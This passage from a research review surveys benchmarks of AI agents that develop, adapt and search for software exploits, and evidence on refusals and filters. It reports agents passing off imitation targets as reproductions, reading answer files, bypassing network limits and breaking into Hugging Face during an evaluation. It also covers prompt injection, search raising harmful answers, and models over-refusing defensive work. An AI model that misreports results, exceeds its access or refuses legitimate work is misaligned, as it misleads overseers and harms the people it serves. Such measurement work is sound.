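Even with a crashing PoC and the defences off, the best model succeeded on only 17.5% of the tasks, and four of the seven models succeeded on fewer than 2%. The percentages would be higher if the benchmark included only exploitable flaws, but nobody knows how many of its 898 flaws can lead to code execution. Together, the models exploited 239, counting some runs of up to six hours. A few of the failures were refusals.

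An agent given a PoC can still have much to do before it has a working exploit. GPT-5.4 started from a five-line PoC for a V8 flaw that became public after the model's training data ended. The PoC crashed only a special version of V8 that developers use for testing, and caused a harmless error on the normal version. The agent worked out why the test version crashed, found a different input that made the normal version read memory it should not have, and built on that until it could run code. The exploit stopped working when the researchers turned the defences back on.

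In 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 exploits and 69 of Mythos Preview's 226, the agent took control through a different flaw from the one it was given. Usually it had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the original. The PoC may still have helped by drawing the agent's attention to a weak part of the program. The benchmark lets experimenters withhold the PoC, but Wang and colleagues report results only with it, so their results don't show how many of these exploits the agents would have produced without it.

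The models' scores are not perfectly comparable, partly because Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model had the same prompt, but Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. Two AI judges reviewed most of the other models' successes, while only one of them, Claude, reviewed those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. In a check against human experts on 58 runs, Claude wrongly accepted two exploits that used an unrelated flaw, and the other judge made no mistakes. These differences are too small to explain the gap between Mythos Preview and most of the other models, but they make its lead over GPT-5.5 less certain.

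Cheng and colleagues also describe ExploitBench, a benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It gives the agent the patch instead of a crashing input and covers 41 flaws in V8. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of them, or 51%, with V8's protective barrier switched on. In ExploitGym, it exploited 38 of 185 V8 flaws, or 21%, with the barrier off. Mythos Preview had up to six attempts at each flaw in ExploitBench but only one in ExploitGym, and the flaws came from different collections, so the higher rate in ExploitBench does not show that a patch is more useful than a PoC.

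Mythos Preview did more than repeat a published exploit for one ExploitBench flaw, CVE-2023-6702. The public exploits worked only some of the time, and the model built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had privately discussed the same approach with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique.

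### Replaying and adapting an exploit

An exploit written for one version of a program may fail on another version with the same flaw, because developers may have renamed functions, moved pages or changed default settings. Running a published exploit unchanged takes little skill, but adapting it requires some understanding of why it works.

In *CrossPloit*, Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often adaptation is necessary and how well agents do it. For each CVE in their set of Python web software, they selected up to five releases from just before the earliest version listed as affected in any of four vulnerability databases. Administrators and security scanners tend to treat such releases as safe.

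The researchers began with 217 CVEs. Public exploits for them were scarce and seldom ran as published, so two experienced annotators wrote their own in about 242 hours of work. They obtained a working PoC for 97 of the CVEs. They then tried each PoC on the older releases, 297 in all, and spent up to an hour on each one adapting it where necessary. They confirmed that 149 of these releases were vulnerable and judged 61 unaffected. The other 87 were inconclusive, for example because the old software would no longer install.

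The unchanged PoC worked on only 22 of the 149 vulnerable releases, or 15%. The other 127 needed an adapted version, so someone who only replayed the exploit would have missed them. These releases were outside the official range, where a PoC is more likely to fail. An attacker targeting a listed version might not have to change anything.

Adapting a PoC to another version of a program can require targeting different code, as with CVE-2024-45230. This flaw in Django, a popular framework for building websites, lets an attacker slow a site down with text that takes very long to process. The original PoC targeted code that was added after Django 4.0, so it ran on that version in 0.006 seconds, wrongly suggesting that the version was safe. Other code in the same function had the same weakness, and an input designed for it took 7.26 seconds.

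### How well agents adapt exploits

The 127 releases that needed an adapted PoC became the benchmark's tasks. The agent received the original PoC, the advisory, the patch, the source code of the older version and a prepared environment to run it in. The agent could change the PoC and its environment but not the vulnerable software. An automatic check looked for the expected effect, and two people then confirmed that the intended flaw had caused it.

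Nguyen-Huu and colleagues tested nine models, each with two agent programs, OpenHands and SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenHands completed the most tasks, 74 (58.3%), and GPT-OSS-120b with SWE-agent completed the fewest, 13 (10.2%). For any one model, the totals with the two programs differed by at most four tasks. An older kind of tool, which can change the exploit's input but not its code or environment, completed 11 tasks.

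Success depended heavily on what had changed between the versions. Some tasks belong to more than one of these categories:

| What the agent had to change | Tasks | Best of the 18 configurations | Opus 4.6 with OpenHands |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Names or locations of functions | 58 | 84.5% | 79.3% |
| Content of the malicious input | 41 | 46.3% | 43.9% |
| Route to the flaw | 29 | 37.9% | 31.0% |
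| Supporting software | 22 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Configuration | 17 | 88.2% | 70.6% |

The agents did worst when the original route no longer reached the flaw and they had to find another, as in the Django example. No configuration completed more than 11 of these 29 tasks. The best score in each category is probably somewhat inflated, because it is the highest of 18 results and each configuration attempted each task only once.

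In one task, the original PoC attacked a page that did not exist in an older version of Zope, a program for running websites, but the flaw was still reachable through another page. The agent, running on Kimi-2.5, received a reply that named the right page, but the agent did not pursue it. After finding nothing like the original page, it concluded that the version was safe.

When stronger models failed, they had more often found the right approach first. In another task, Opus 4.6 correctly adapted an attack that makes a program use too much memory, but it measured memory use in the wrong process and decided that the attack had failed. In about 60% of its failures with OpenHands, Opus 4.6 had the right strategy but did not complete or confirm the exploit, compared with 36% for GPT-OSS-120b. Opus 4.6 had fewer failures of this kind in absolute numbers (about 32 against 39), but they made up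 a larger share because it also had fewer failures of other kinds.

### Removing the published exploit

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues also tested how much the original PoC helped. They repeated all 127 tasks using OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but without the PoC or the specification of its environment. The agent still had the advisory, the patch, the source code, the prepared environment for the older version, the automatic check and the same computing budget.

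| What the agent received | Tasks completed out of 127 | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 64 | 50.4% |
| Everything except the PoC and its environment specification | 19 | 15.0% |

The agent completed 3.4 times as many tasks with the full package as without it (64 versus 19), a difference of 35.4 percentage points. Each condition had only one run per task, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly 25 to 46 percentage points.

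The test cannot show how much of this gain came from the exploit itself, because the researchers at once removed both the exploit, which shows how to reach the flaw, and a specification of the software versions, supporting packages and settings that the exploit needs. An agent without that specification may fully understand the flaw but still fail to get the program into a state where an attack can work.

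The agent completed 19 tasks with neither the environment specification nor the exploit and 64 with both, but these results don't show how much each item helped. Suppose it would complete 60 with the specification alone. The specification would then account for 41 of the 45 extra tasks and the exploit for only four. If it would instead complete 20, the specification would account for one and the exploit for 44. It is also possible that neither item helps much without the other. As Nguyen-Huu and colleagues acknowledge, finding out would require a test that withholds only the exploit.

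The agent always had a prepared environment for the target version, so the specification is less likely to explain the whole gap. But some tasks require a different database, an older version of Python or unusual settings, and the original specification could help with these.

The benchmark may overstate how useful a typical public exploit is, for two reasons. The annotators carefully wrote and tested their PoCs, while much public exploit code is incomplete or doesn't run. They also included a task only if one of them had adapted the PoC within an hour, which skews the set towards flaws for which the PoC is a good starting point.

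However, the agent without the PoC still had the advisory and the patch, so the 45 tasks measure only what the package added to that material. An agent that started with nothing might have gained more. The 19 successes show that the agent could sometimes derive an exploit from the patch, the advisory and the source code. Removing the advisory and any PoC had a smaller effect on CVE-GENIE, but that test used only flaws that the system could already reproduce.

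### Whether stronger models need published exploits less

There is good evidence that stronger models need published exploits less in the sense that they succeed more often without them. There is very little evidence that an exploit adds less to their success, although both claims seem natural to infer because stronger models can work out more for themselves.

Anthropic's Firefox results support the first claim. Every model started with the same patches and no published exploit, and the number of flaws they could trigger rose from two with Opus 4.5 to 14 with Mythos Preview. Tran and colleagues found a similar difference on 190 flaws in JavaScript packages. When simply asked to write a PoC from the patch, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 19.5% and the newer Qwen3.7-Plus on 77.9%. Memorization may explain part of this gap, because some of the flaws are old, such as the one in dirty-json, which dates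 from 2018.

The more capable model also needed less help from the software around it. PoCGen's program analysis raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 19.5% to 48.4% but lowered Qwen3.7-Plus's from 77.9% to 64.2%. Those results measure the effect of tools rather than published information. PoCEvolve succeeded on 71.7% of the flaws when it had both the patch and a detailed vulnerability report, compared with 58.4% when it used GPT-4o-mini and had only the patch. If GPT-4o-mini produced both figures, the report added 13.3 percentage points to the weaker model's success rate. We would need the same two results for Qwen3.7-Plus to tell whether the report helps the stronger model less.

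Pu and colleagues come closest to directly testing the second claim. They ran two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex on the same 100 Linux flaws. One version was a stronger model and also reasoned for longer. Both always had the changed code, but in one condition the researchers removed the commit message. An attempt counted as a success if it crashed the kernel, even if it didn't take control of it.

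| Setting | With commit message | Without commit message | Loss in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stronger | 56% | 39% | 17 |
| Weaker | 47% | 36% | 11 |

The stronger setting lost 30% of its successes and the weaker one lost 23%, which is the opposite of what the inference predicts. The difference could easily be chance, since each figure comes from one run per flaw. When Pu and colleagues repeated the stronger setting with nothing changed, its success rate fell from 56% to 52%. The results therefore do not show that stronger models depend more on commit messages, but they also do not support the idea that stronger models depend less on them.

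A commit message also gives much less information than an exploit. Only eight of the 100 messages gave steps for triggering the flaw, and removing those eight led to a net loss of two successes in both settings. Most of the overall loss came from removing messages that acknowledged the flaw without explaining how to trigger it, so even a brief explanation of the change helped the agents.

The other experiments can't settle the question. CrossPloit's test without the PoC used only Sonnet 4.6. ExploitGym always supplied a PoC, and the first stage of Anthropic's study never did. Comparing success rates across them would be misleading because they tested different software, and their criteria for success ranged from slowing a web page to taking full control of Windows.

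A published exploit also need not become steadily less useful as models improve. A weak model may gain little because it can't use what it reads. GLM-5.1 exploited the intended flaw in only four of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, although it was given an input that triggered a crash for each one. A better model may gain more because it can build on the same material. The gain must shrink only when a model can solve nearly every task without help.

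Mythos Preview was close to that limit for crashes but not for exploits. Given only the patches, it crashed 14 of the 18 Firefox targets, so published crashing PoCs could have helped it crash at most four more. It took control of only eight, so published working exploits could have helped it take control of at most ten more. On Windows, where it also had the advisories, published PoCs could have helped it crash at most three more targets, and published exploits could have helped it take control of at most 13 more.

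## Agents that look up exploits for themselves

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave the agent a description, patch or exploit. An agent that relies on the web has to find this material, check that it fits the target and get it working. Several teams have tested agents on part or all of this process, and their agents usually found information about a known flaw easily. They failed more often at identifying the target's software, getting it running or configuring the exploit. None of the exploitation studies compared the same agent on the same tasks with and without web search, so they can't show how much search helps.

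### Searching in two rounds

*PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system that searches for exploits itself. It carries out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that show an organisation where its defences fail, and divides the work among four agents. The reconnaissance agent examines the target and lists the software running on it. The search agent looks for weaknesses in that software and for exploits. The planning agent decides which exploits to try, and the execution agent runs them and corrects errors.

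The search agent works in two rounds. It first uses a general search engine and vulnerability databases to find known flaws that might affect the software. It then uses what it found to search the web and code repositories for exploits. After each round, a language model summarises each document separately, noting details such as which versions a flaw affects or what an exploit needs to run. The system stores these summaries in a database for the other agents, because the models it used could easily lose track of earlier findings during a long test.

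Shen and colleagues tested PentestAgent on 67 targets from VulHub, a public collection of ready-made vulnerable systems. They classed 50 targets as easy, 11 as medium and six as hard. PentestAgent received only each target's network address and had to exploit the flaw without human help. It succeeded on 74.2% of targets with GPT-4 and 60.6% with GPT-3.5. These percentages match 49 and 40 successes out of 66, so the results may leave out one target.

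The researchers also scored each stage separately, assuming that the earlier stages had succeeded. The search stage counted as complete if the system identified an exploit that they could confirm worked. They give these completion rates:

| Model and difficulty | Identified the software | Found a working exploit | Ran the exploit successfully |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, easy | 100% | 100% | 81.8% |
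| GPT-3.5, easy | 92% | 96% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, medium | 66.7% | 100% | 50% |

In all three cases, the system had the most trouble running the exploit. On the hard targets, GPT-4 identified the software only half the time, and GPT-3.5 exploited none. The vulnerabilities in VulHub are well known, so exploits for them are probably easier to find than those for most CVEs.

The researchers did not test the system without the search agent, so it is unclear how much the agent contributed. Their ablation study (a test that removes or replaces part of a system) replaced only the language model. On a subset of 13 targets, all four models, including the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, found a working exploit every time. The models differed in how well they identified the software and ran the exploit.

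Shen and colleagues take the modest gap in performance between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as a sign that PentestAgent doesn't rely heavily on what the model already knows. This is plausible, because GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have recalled anything published later. But most of the targets were easy, and both models may have known about the older flaws. Comparing GPT-3.5's results on flaws from before and after September 2021 would help separate recall from search.

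Shen and colleagues also compared PentestAgent with PentestGPT, an earlier system that leaves the searching to a person. Both used GPT-3.5 on 11 practice machines from HackTheBox, a security training site. PentestAgent took an average of 172 seconds to carry out an exploit, against 364 for PentestGPT, and it gathered information more than five times as fast. PentestGPT was slightly faster at the stage that includes the search. A PhD student made decisions and carried out steps for PentestGPT throughout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automatic search.

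Some of PentestAgent's failures began before it searched for anything. It could recognise a web server but miss a component running on it, such as the email library PHPMailer. It then had no reason to look for flaws in that component.

Other failures came after PentestAgent had found an exploit. Some exploits required a password, a specialised tool or a file that someone had to upload by hand. In other cases, the model could supply the wrong settings, treat the exploit as faulty and try to repair code that already worked. PentestAgent usually had several exploits for the same flaw, so it could try another.

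### Choosing and configuring a packaged exploit

A packaged exploit should leave an agent with less to do, because someone has already written and tested the code. *AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) tested how well an agent could use one. Eleven of its 33 tasks involved real CVEs from 2014 to 2024, chosen only from flaws for which Metasploit already had an exploit. Metasploit was installed on the agent's machine, so the agent didn't need the web to find the code. It had to locate the target on a small network, work out what was vulnerable, run the exploit and read a hidden file.

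Running on GPT-4o, the agent completed one of the 11 tasks. The researchers report its progress in percentages, which correspond to the following counts:

| Stage | Tasks that reached the stage | Tasks that passed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Find the target on the network | 11 | 11 |
| Identify the vulnerable application | 11 | 6 |
| Choose the right exploit | 6 | 5 |
| Configure the exploit correctly | 5 | 3 |

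When the agent had identified its target, it chose the right exploit in five of six cases (83%), but it misconfigured two of those five. Nearly half the tasks had already failed by then, because the agent tended to rely on the names a network scanner reported instead of examining the application itself. PentestAgent missed web components for a similar reason.

The researchers also tested a version in which a person gave the agent one small step at a time and adjusted the next step after reading its report. This version completed eight of the 11 tasks with the same model and exploit library, so a lack of exploit code can't explain most of the fully autonomous agent's failures. The person could also point out the agent's mistakes, so part of the improvement came from human skill.

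Gioacchini and colleagues suspect that recall affected results on some of the other 22 tasks, which they based on exercises from security courses. The autonomous agent solved none of the four cryptography tasks. The researchers' untested explanation is that GPT-4o had probably seen fewer examples of such attacks in training, because blogs and forums cover them less thoroughly.

### Starting from only a CVE number

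ReproBench, which gave agents only a CVE number, tested newer models on a longer task. It ran five models three times on each of 30 device flaws, for 450 runs in total. The devices were mostly home and office routers, with a few others such as cameras and a doorbell. Ten flaws were buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. Another ten were command injections, in which the device runs an attacker's text as a command. The remaining ten let an attacker get past a login or another access check.

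Each run started in a fresh, isolated environment. The agent wrote a plan, carried it out and summarised what it had done. It did not know that the researchers would score its work in six phases: gathering information, obtaining the firmware (the device's built-in software), unpacking it, identifying the faulty program, getting that program running and triggering the flaw.

The first four phases were worth 15 points each and the last two 20 points each. An AI grader awarded points for evidence such as a downloaded file or a line in a log. Agents earned nothing in the last two phases for using an imitation of the device. An agent came close to full success on a flaw if at least one of its three runs earned 15 or more of the 20 points for triggering it. The overall score also partly reflected the quality of the plan.

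| Model | Flaws with near-full success out of 30 | Average overall score out of 100, best of three runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | 5 | 64.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0 | 52.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1 | 43.6 |

MiMo-V2.5 had the second-highest average score but reproduced no flaws. An agent could earn up to 68 of the 100 points for its plan and the first four phases, so the overall score is a poor measure of whether an agent could exploit anything.

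The eight near-full successes involved only five of the 30 flaws. Sixteen runs, or 3.6% of all runs, triggered a flaw on the real software. Six used software from a Xiaomi router with the same type of processor as the test machine, so the software could run directly. Another six used a version of MikroTik's router system that runs as a virtual machine. In the last four, GLM-5.2 ran programs from D-Link and Tenda routers in an emulator, which imitates a different type of processor, and supplied substitutes for parts of the missing hardware.

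In tests by He and colleagues, the four runs on D-Link and Tenda software succeeded through emulation, even though those devices had a different type of processor from the test machine. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that agents could succeed only when the processor types matched, although matching hardware did make the task easier.

### Finding information and using it

ReproBench's agents were much better at the first phase than at the last two. In each model's best run on each flaw, they averaged 13.9 out of 15 (93%) for gathering information, 3.7 out of 20 for getting the program running, and 2.8 out of 20 for triggering the flaw. Most of the points for triggering came from writing a PoC, not from showing that it worked on the real program.

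The score for gathering information doesn't show how much the agents found by searching. It covered basic facts such as the vendor, the affected version and the faulty function, which a model could have remembered for the older flaws. The flaws were also well documented, and an agent might fail much earlier on a poorly documented CVE.

The researchers identified the main cause of failure in 423 of the 450 runs:

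| Main cause of failure | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| The agent substituted an imitation for the real device | 204 | 45.3% |
| It could not get the device's program running | 93 | 20.7% |
| It could not obtain the right firmware | 75 | 16.7% |
| It could not unpack the firmware, or analysed files from elsewhere | 36 | 8.0% |
| The test environment caused problems | 15 | 3.3% |

An agent might write a small program with the same kind of flaw as the real software, attack it successfully and produce a detailed report with genuine crash messages. Someone who read only the report could mistake this for a successful reproduction. Stronger models did not necessarily make fewer such substitutions, which led He and colleagues to attribute them to the difficulty of the task and the models' default behavior.

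The type of flaw also affected how far the agents went. They obtained the firmware in 73% of runs on buffer overflows, whose effects depend on how the real program uses memory. In half the runs on command injections, they scored nothing after gathering information. He and colleagues think this is because a short script can demonstrate a command injection, so the agents treated the real firmware as largely unnecessary.

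Agents also had to search for the firmware, and they often gave up too soon. For one Xiaomi flaw, the agent checked the manufacturer's download server, where the firmware was publicly available, in only one of 15 runs. In the other 14, it assumed that it could not get the firmware and built an imitation. On 19 flaws, a few runs did well in a phase and most did badly. For 12 of these, the runs first diverged when the agents had to obtain the firmware.

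GLM-5.2 averaged 11.5 out of 15 for obtaining firmware, compared with 7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also made the best plans for what to do if a step failed. He et al. attribute its lead more to this persistence than to better reasoning. They used only one agent program, OpenCode, so the models might rank differently in another.

Specialised knowledge also mattered. For one D-Link flaw, the manufacturer had encrypted the firmware, and the agent knew which tool would decrypt it in only four of 15 runs. In other runs, it used a standard unpacking tool and got an empty folder. Search could help, but only if the agent recognised that the file was encrypted and looked for a suitable tool. An agent that searched only for the CVE number would probably not find one.

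### When agents look up the answers

When a benchmark is built from old vulnerabilities, an agent may find the complete answer online. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) studied agents repairing 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects. The developers' fix for each bug was already public, so an agent that found it could repair the program without working out the answer itself.

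In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a bug in xz, a package that handles compressed files. The researchers used the default settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which allow web search. After reading the bug description, the agent opened four web pages, the last of which contained the developers' fix. It then made a similar fix and cited the page in its closing message. The agent's fix passed both the test based on the proof of concept (PoC) and the developers' own test, so the researchers could not have detected the lookup from the score alone.

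Le and colleagues saw agents look up exploits for themselves in several cases. They describe five kinds of incident that distorted scores, each affecting about 5% to 32% of cases in a full run. The lowest and highest figures come from incidents that did not involve the web, so the range is only a rough guide to how common these lookups were.

Even with its search tool turned off, an agent with a command line can still contact websites, and some answers may already be on its machine. In one test, the researchers left a project's full history of changes in place. The agent read in the bug description that an earlier bug had returned, so it looked up the old fix and copied its approach. In another test, the agent could read the researchers' scoring files, which included the correct repair.

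Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would also look at the old fix, and that the agent's strategy was sensible. A lookup does invalidate a test of whether an agent can understand a flaw by itself. But if researchers want to know what an attacker's agent could do with the public web, preventing lookups would make the agent look less capable than it is.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation went beyond public information and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

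Some researchers restrict agents' network access and then check what the agents tried to look up. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this in tests on 13 Android apps. Five agents each had two hours to find a vulnerability and build an exploit for it. In one condition, they had restricted network access and only the finished app, with its internal names scrambled. In the other, they also had the app's source code and unrestricted network access. An attack counted as successful if it broke at least one of the security rules the researchers had written for the app.

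With two attempts at each task, the agents succeeded on 36 of 125 tasks (28.8%) in the restricted condition and 41 of 125 (32.8%) in the open one. This small difference can't be attributed to the network, because the source code and the scrambling also changed. Two of the five agents had the same success rate in both conditions, but they also refused part of the work, which further complicates comparisons between agents.

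The agents also had little to look up. Zhang and colleagues checked successful attacks against a set of 24 reference flaws and traced attacks to 19 of them. Nobody had reported 23 of the 24 before the researchers built and ran the benchmark. An agent could find the code of these open-source apps on the web, but rarely a description of the flaw. MobileCybench therefore mainly measures how well agents discover new vulnerabilities.

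Its audit shows how hard it is to cut off an agent's access to information. In some successful runs with the restricted network, the network blocked agents' attempts to look up an app's public source code. But some models have a built-in web search that bypassed the benchmark's restrictions because it runs through the AI company's servers. The researchers had to check each conversation's records to see whether the agents had used it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a restricted network does not stop a model from remembering source code it saw in training.

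### Unsuitable and malicious results

Material that an agent finds for itself may not suit its target. In ReproBench, some agents downloaded the wrong version of the firmware. Others mistook manufacturers' open-source code releases for the firmware, but those releases lacked files needed to run the program. Some analysed a program they had found beside a published PoC without checking whether it came from the affected device.

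PentestAgent tries to avoid such mistakes by reading each code repository before using it. The language model checks whether the repository contains a relevant exploit, which versions the exploit works on and what it needs to run. This can rule out obvious mismatches, but as CrossPloit showed, an exploit for the right flaw may still fail on another version of the same program.

The form of a PoC can also determine how useful it is. Le and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 a PoC for some of the bugs it had to repair. For 62 bugs in Go programs, the PoC was readable source code. With it, the share of repairs that blocked the PoC rose from 69.4% to 95.2%. For 25 bugs in C and C++ programs, the PoC was usually a data file that caused a crash, and the share was 92% with or without it.

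A source-code PoC shows which function to call and what goes wrong, whereas a crashing data file reveals little by itself. But the C and C++ results left little room for improvement, and those bug descriptions already included a record of where the program crashed. The experiment suggests that a readable PoC helps an agent understand a flaw, but because it measured repairs rather than attacks, it can't show how much more often the agent would exploit one.

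Some published exploits are fake or malicious, and may do nothing or install malware on the computer of the person who runs them. An agent that automatically downloads and runs exploits exposes its user to the same danger. PentestAgent checks whether an exploit fits the target, but code could pass all of its checks and still contain malware.

An attacker can also plant instructions on a web page for the model that reads it, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI tested such attacks on deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web over many steps, and reported the tests in the feature's safety document, the *Deep Research System Card* (2025). OpenAI tried to make the model give false answers, recommend a website or carry out an unrelated task.

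Before OpenAI added its safeguards, between 1.5% and 4.0% of the text attacks succeeded, depending on their aim. Afterwards, at most 0.5% did. Attacks in a second set, which also involved other media such as images, succeeded between 5.4% and 18.5% of the time before the safeguards and at most 2.6% afterwards. OpenAI expects some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests. These figures also don't indicate how often an agent would run a malicious exploit, because the agent is already going to run the code, so whoever wrote it doesn't have to change the agent's instructions.

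### Measuring what search adds

To isolate the value of search, researchers would have to run an agent on the same exploit tasks with and without web access, changing nothing else. None of the exploitation studies did this. Fang and colleagues' agent always had web search, and Shen and colleagues never removed their search agent. CrossPloit's test without the PoC measured how much the material researchers supplied helped the agent, not the agent's ability to find it.

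OpenAI tested deep research with and without browsing in evaluations of cybersecurity and other risks. It said it wanted to find the settings that brought out the model's highest capability. A company can use such tests to judge how dangerous a model might be without learning why one setting works better than another. The released version of deep research could read web pages, but it ran code in an environment without internet access. It could therefore find an exploit but not run it from that environment against a system on the internet.

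A direct test would need the usual controls against recall and a log of the pages the agent opened. It would also need two controls that the benchmark studies found necessary: blocking built-in search as well as ordinary web access, and removing answers from the agent's machine.

Until someone runs such a test, a simple calculation shows what the result would depend on. Let *f* be the chance that the agent finds useful material, *u* its success rate when it has that material and *b* its success rate without it. If a failed search costs the agent nothing, then:

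- Success rate with search = *f* × *u* + (1 − *f*) × *b*
- Gain from search = *f* × (*u* − *b*)

In CrossPloit, giving agents the proof-of-concept exploit and its environment specification raised the success rate by 35.4 percentage points. If an agent could find equally good material for half the flaws, search would raise its success rate by 17.7 points, assuming such material is no easier to find for simple flaws than for difficult ones. The gain would be smaller if agents mostly found exploits for flaws they could have exploited anyway.

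PentestAgent's results suggest that *f* can be close to 1 for well-known flaws, since the system nearly always found a working exploit. ReproBench suggests that *u* can still be very low when the agent has to obtain and run the target itself, though *u* could be higher against a live device. The CrossPloit figure is probably too high for exploits from the open web, which are often less reliable than the PoCs in that test.

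## What models refuse, and whether retrieval changes it

The calculation above assumes that the agent attempts every task, but search could also raise its success rate by making it refuse less often. A model that refuses to write an exploit for a known flaw might, once it has web search, find, summarise or adapt a published one. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of this for exploit code. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of harmful request, where search usually made models refuse less.

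A model may agree to find, summarise or adapt an exploit without agreeing to all three. For example, it might link to a page that contains an exploit but decline to change a line of the code. Search could also lead a model to refuse a request it would otherwise have answered, because a page full of attack code makes the purpose of the request plainer.

### Where a refusal could act

A refusal by the model, or a filter outside it, could stop a search agent at any of these steps:

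| Step | What could stop the agent |
|---|---|
| Request | The model declines, or a filter blocks the message |
| Query | The model declines to search, or the search tool returns nothing |
| Page | A filter removes pages with exploit code before the model reads them |
| Adaptation | The model declines to change the exploit, or a filter withholds the reply |
| Execution | The program that carries out the agent's commands blocks the exploit or asks a person first |

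A filter applied to the request can check only a few sentences. A filter applied at execution can check the finished code and the target's address, but by then the agent may already have told the user where to find the exploit. That is enough for a skilled user, though someone who can't adapt or run the code would still need the agent to do it.

### How often models refuse exploit work

In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model for approved security researchers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often four versions of its models completed a set of advanced security requests:

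| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without OpenAI's external filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The requests involved getting past logins, raising privileges, combining several flaws into one attack and "other advanced cybersecurity scenarios". OpenAI wrote the requests itself and has not published them or said how many there are. The score measures whether a model responds, not whether its code works. OpenAI doesn't say whether the models had web search or whether any of the requests concerned flaws with a published exploit.

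OpenAI created the set behind the 1.5% figure to show how much less often the new model refuses, so the set probably contains mostly requests that the standard model declines. The figure is therefore not a general refusal rate for exploit work. GPT-5.6 Sol declined nearly everything in that set but readily developed exploits on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Without the external filters, Sol did better on ExploitBench than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard step limit. One likely reason for the difference is that ExploitBench runs on a test system, whereas OpenAI's example of a request that Sol still declines involves testing a company's live systems.

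ExploitGym measured the effect of the filters more directly. In its main results, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws with OpenAI's filters off. Wang and colleagues then turned the filters back on and used the standard instructions. The filters prevented every exploit in these runs, in which nobody tried to get round them. In 88.2% of cases, they stopped the agent before it used any tools. In the remaining 11.8%, the agent made an average of 4.4 requests to the model, but it only examined the target and made no progress towards an exploit.

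Refusals by the models themselves were much rarer in ExploitGym. With the filters off, GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the 898 tasks (4.0%) and GLM-5.1 declined 23 (2.6%). Filters provided almost all of the protection in ExploitGym but almost none in OpenAI's set, where removing them raised Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point. A study of how search affects refusal would have to test the model and its filters separately, because search could affect one and not the other.

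A study of refusals would have to distinguish refusing from giving up. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged that the flaw could not be exploited. In the final score, stopping early looks the same as a refusal.

Models also refuse legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from an authorised network-defence competition. The models refused 291 (12.2%), with rates ranging from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one whose developer emphasised safety. They refused 30.5% of requests that used the vocabulary of attacks, compared with 11.2% of similar requests without it.

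That finding complicates the hypothesis. Pages about exploits contain many attack terms. If models react to these terms on a web page as they do in a request, search could make the models refuse more often.

### Harmful requests with and without search

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, compared four small open models with search agents built on the same models. Each agent could decide whether to search, up to three times per request, and received three documents each time. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on two sets of harmful requests, the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), with 919 requests, and StrongREJECT, with 313:

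| Model | RRB, no search | RRB, search agent | StrongREJECT, no search | StrongREJECT, search agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion parameters | 29.8 | 39.8 | 31.3 | 52.7 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 16.2 | 29.1 | 14.3 | 27.3 |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion | 5.9 | 12.7 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Qwen-2.5, 14 billion | 10.5 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 7.9 |

The three smaller models gave harmful answers considerably more often with search, but the largest model's rate hardly changed. On a third set of requests, written to defeat safeguards, the models gave harmful answers more than half the time even without search, and search changed the rates by at most about two percentage points.

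The example requests that Zhan and colleagues print are about tax evasion, fake bomb threats and political disinformation, not exploits. The judge's instructions count help with cybercrime and malware as harmful, so the sets may include some requests of that kind, but the researchers don't report them separately. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which would seldom contain working exploit code, so the increase is unlikely to come from agents copying ready-made attacks.

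Agents gave harmful answers most often when they had made at least one unsafe query, and least often when they had not searched. This doesn't prove that searching caused the harm, because an agent that refuses a request outright has no reason to search. The group without searches therefore includes many requests that would have been refused anyway. A version of the system that retrieved documents for every request provides better evidence. With the 14-billion-parameter model, this version gave harmful answers to 21.7% of the RRB requests, about twice the rate without retrieval.

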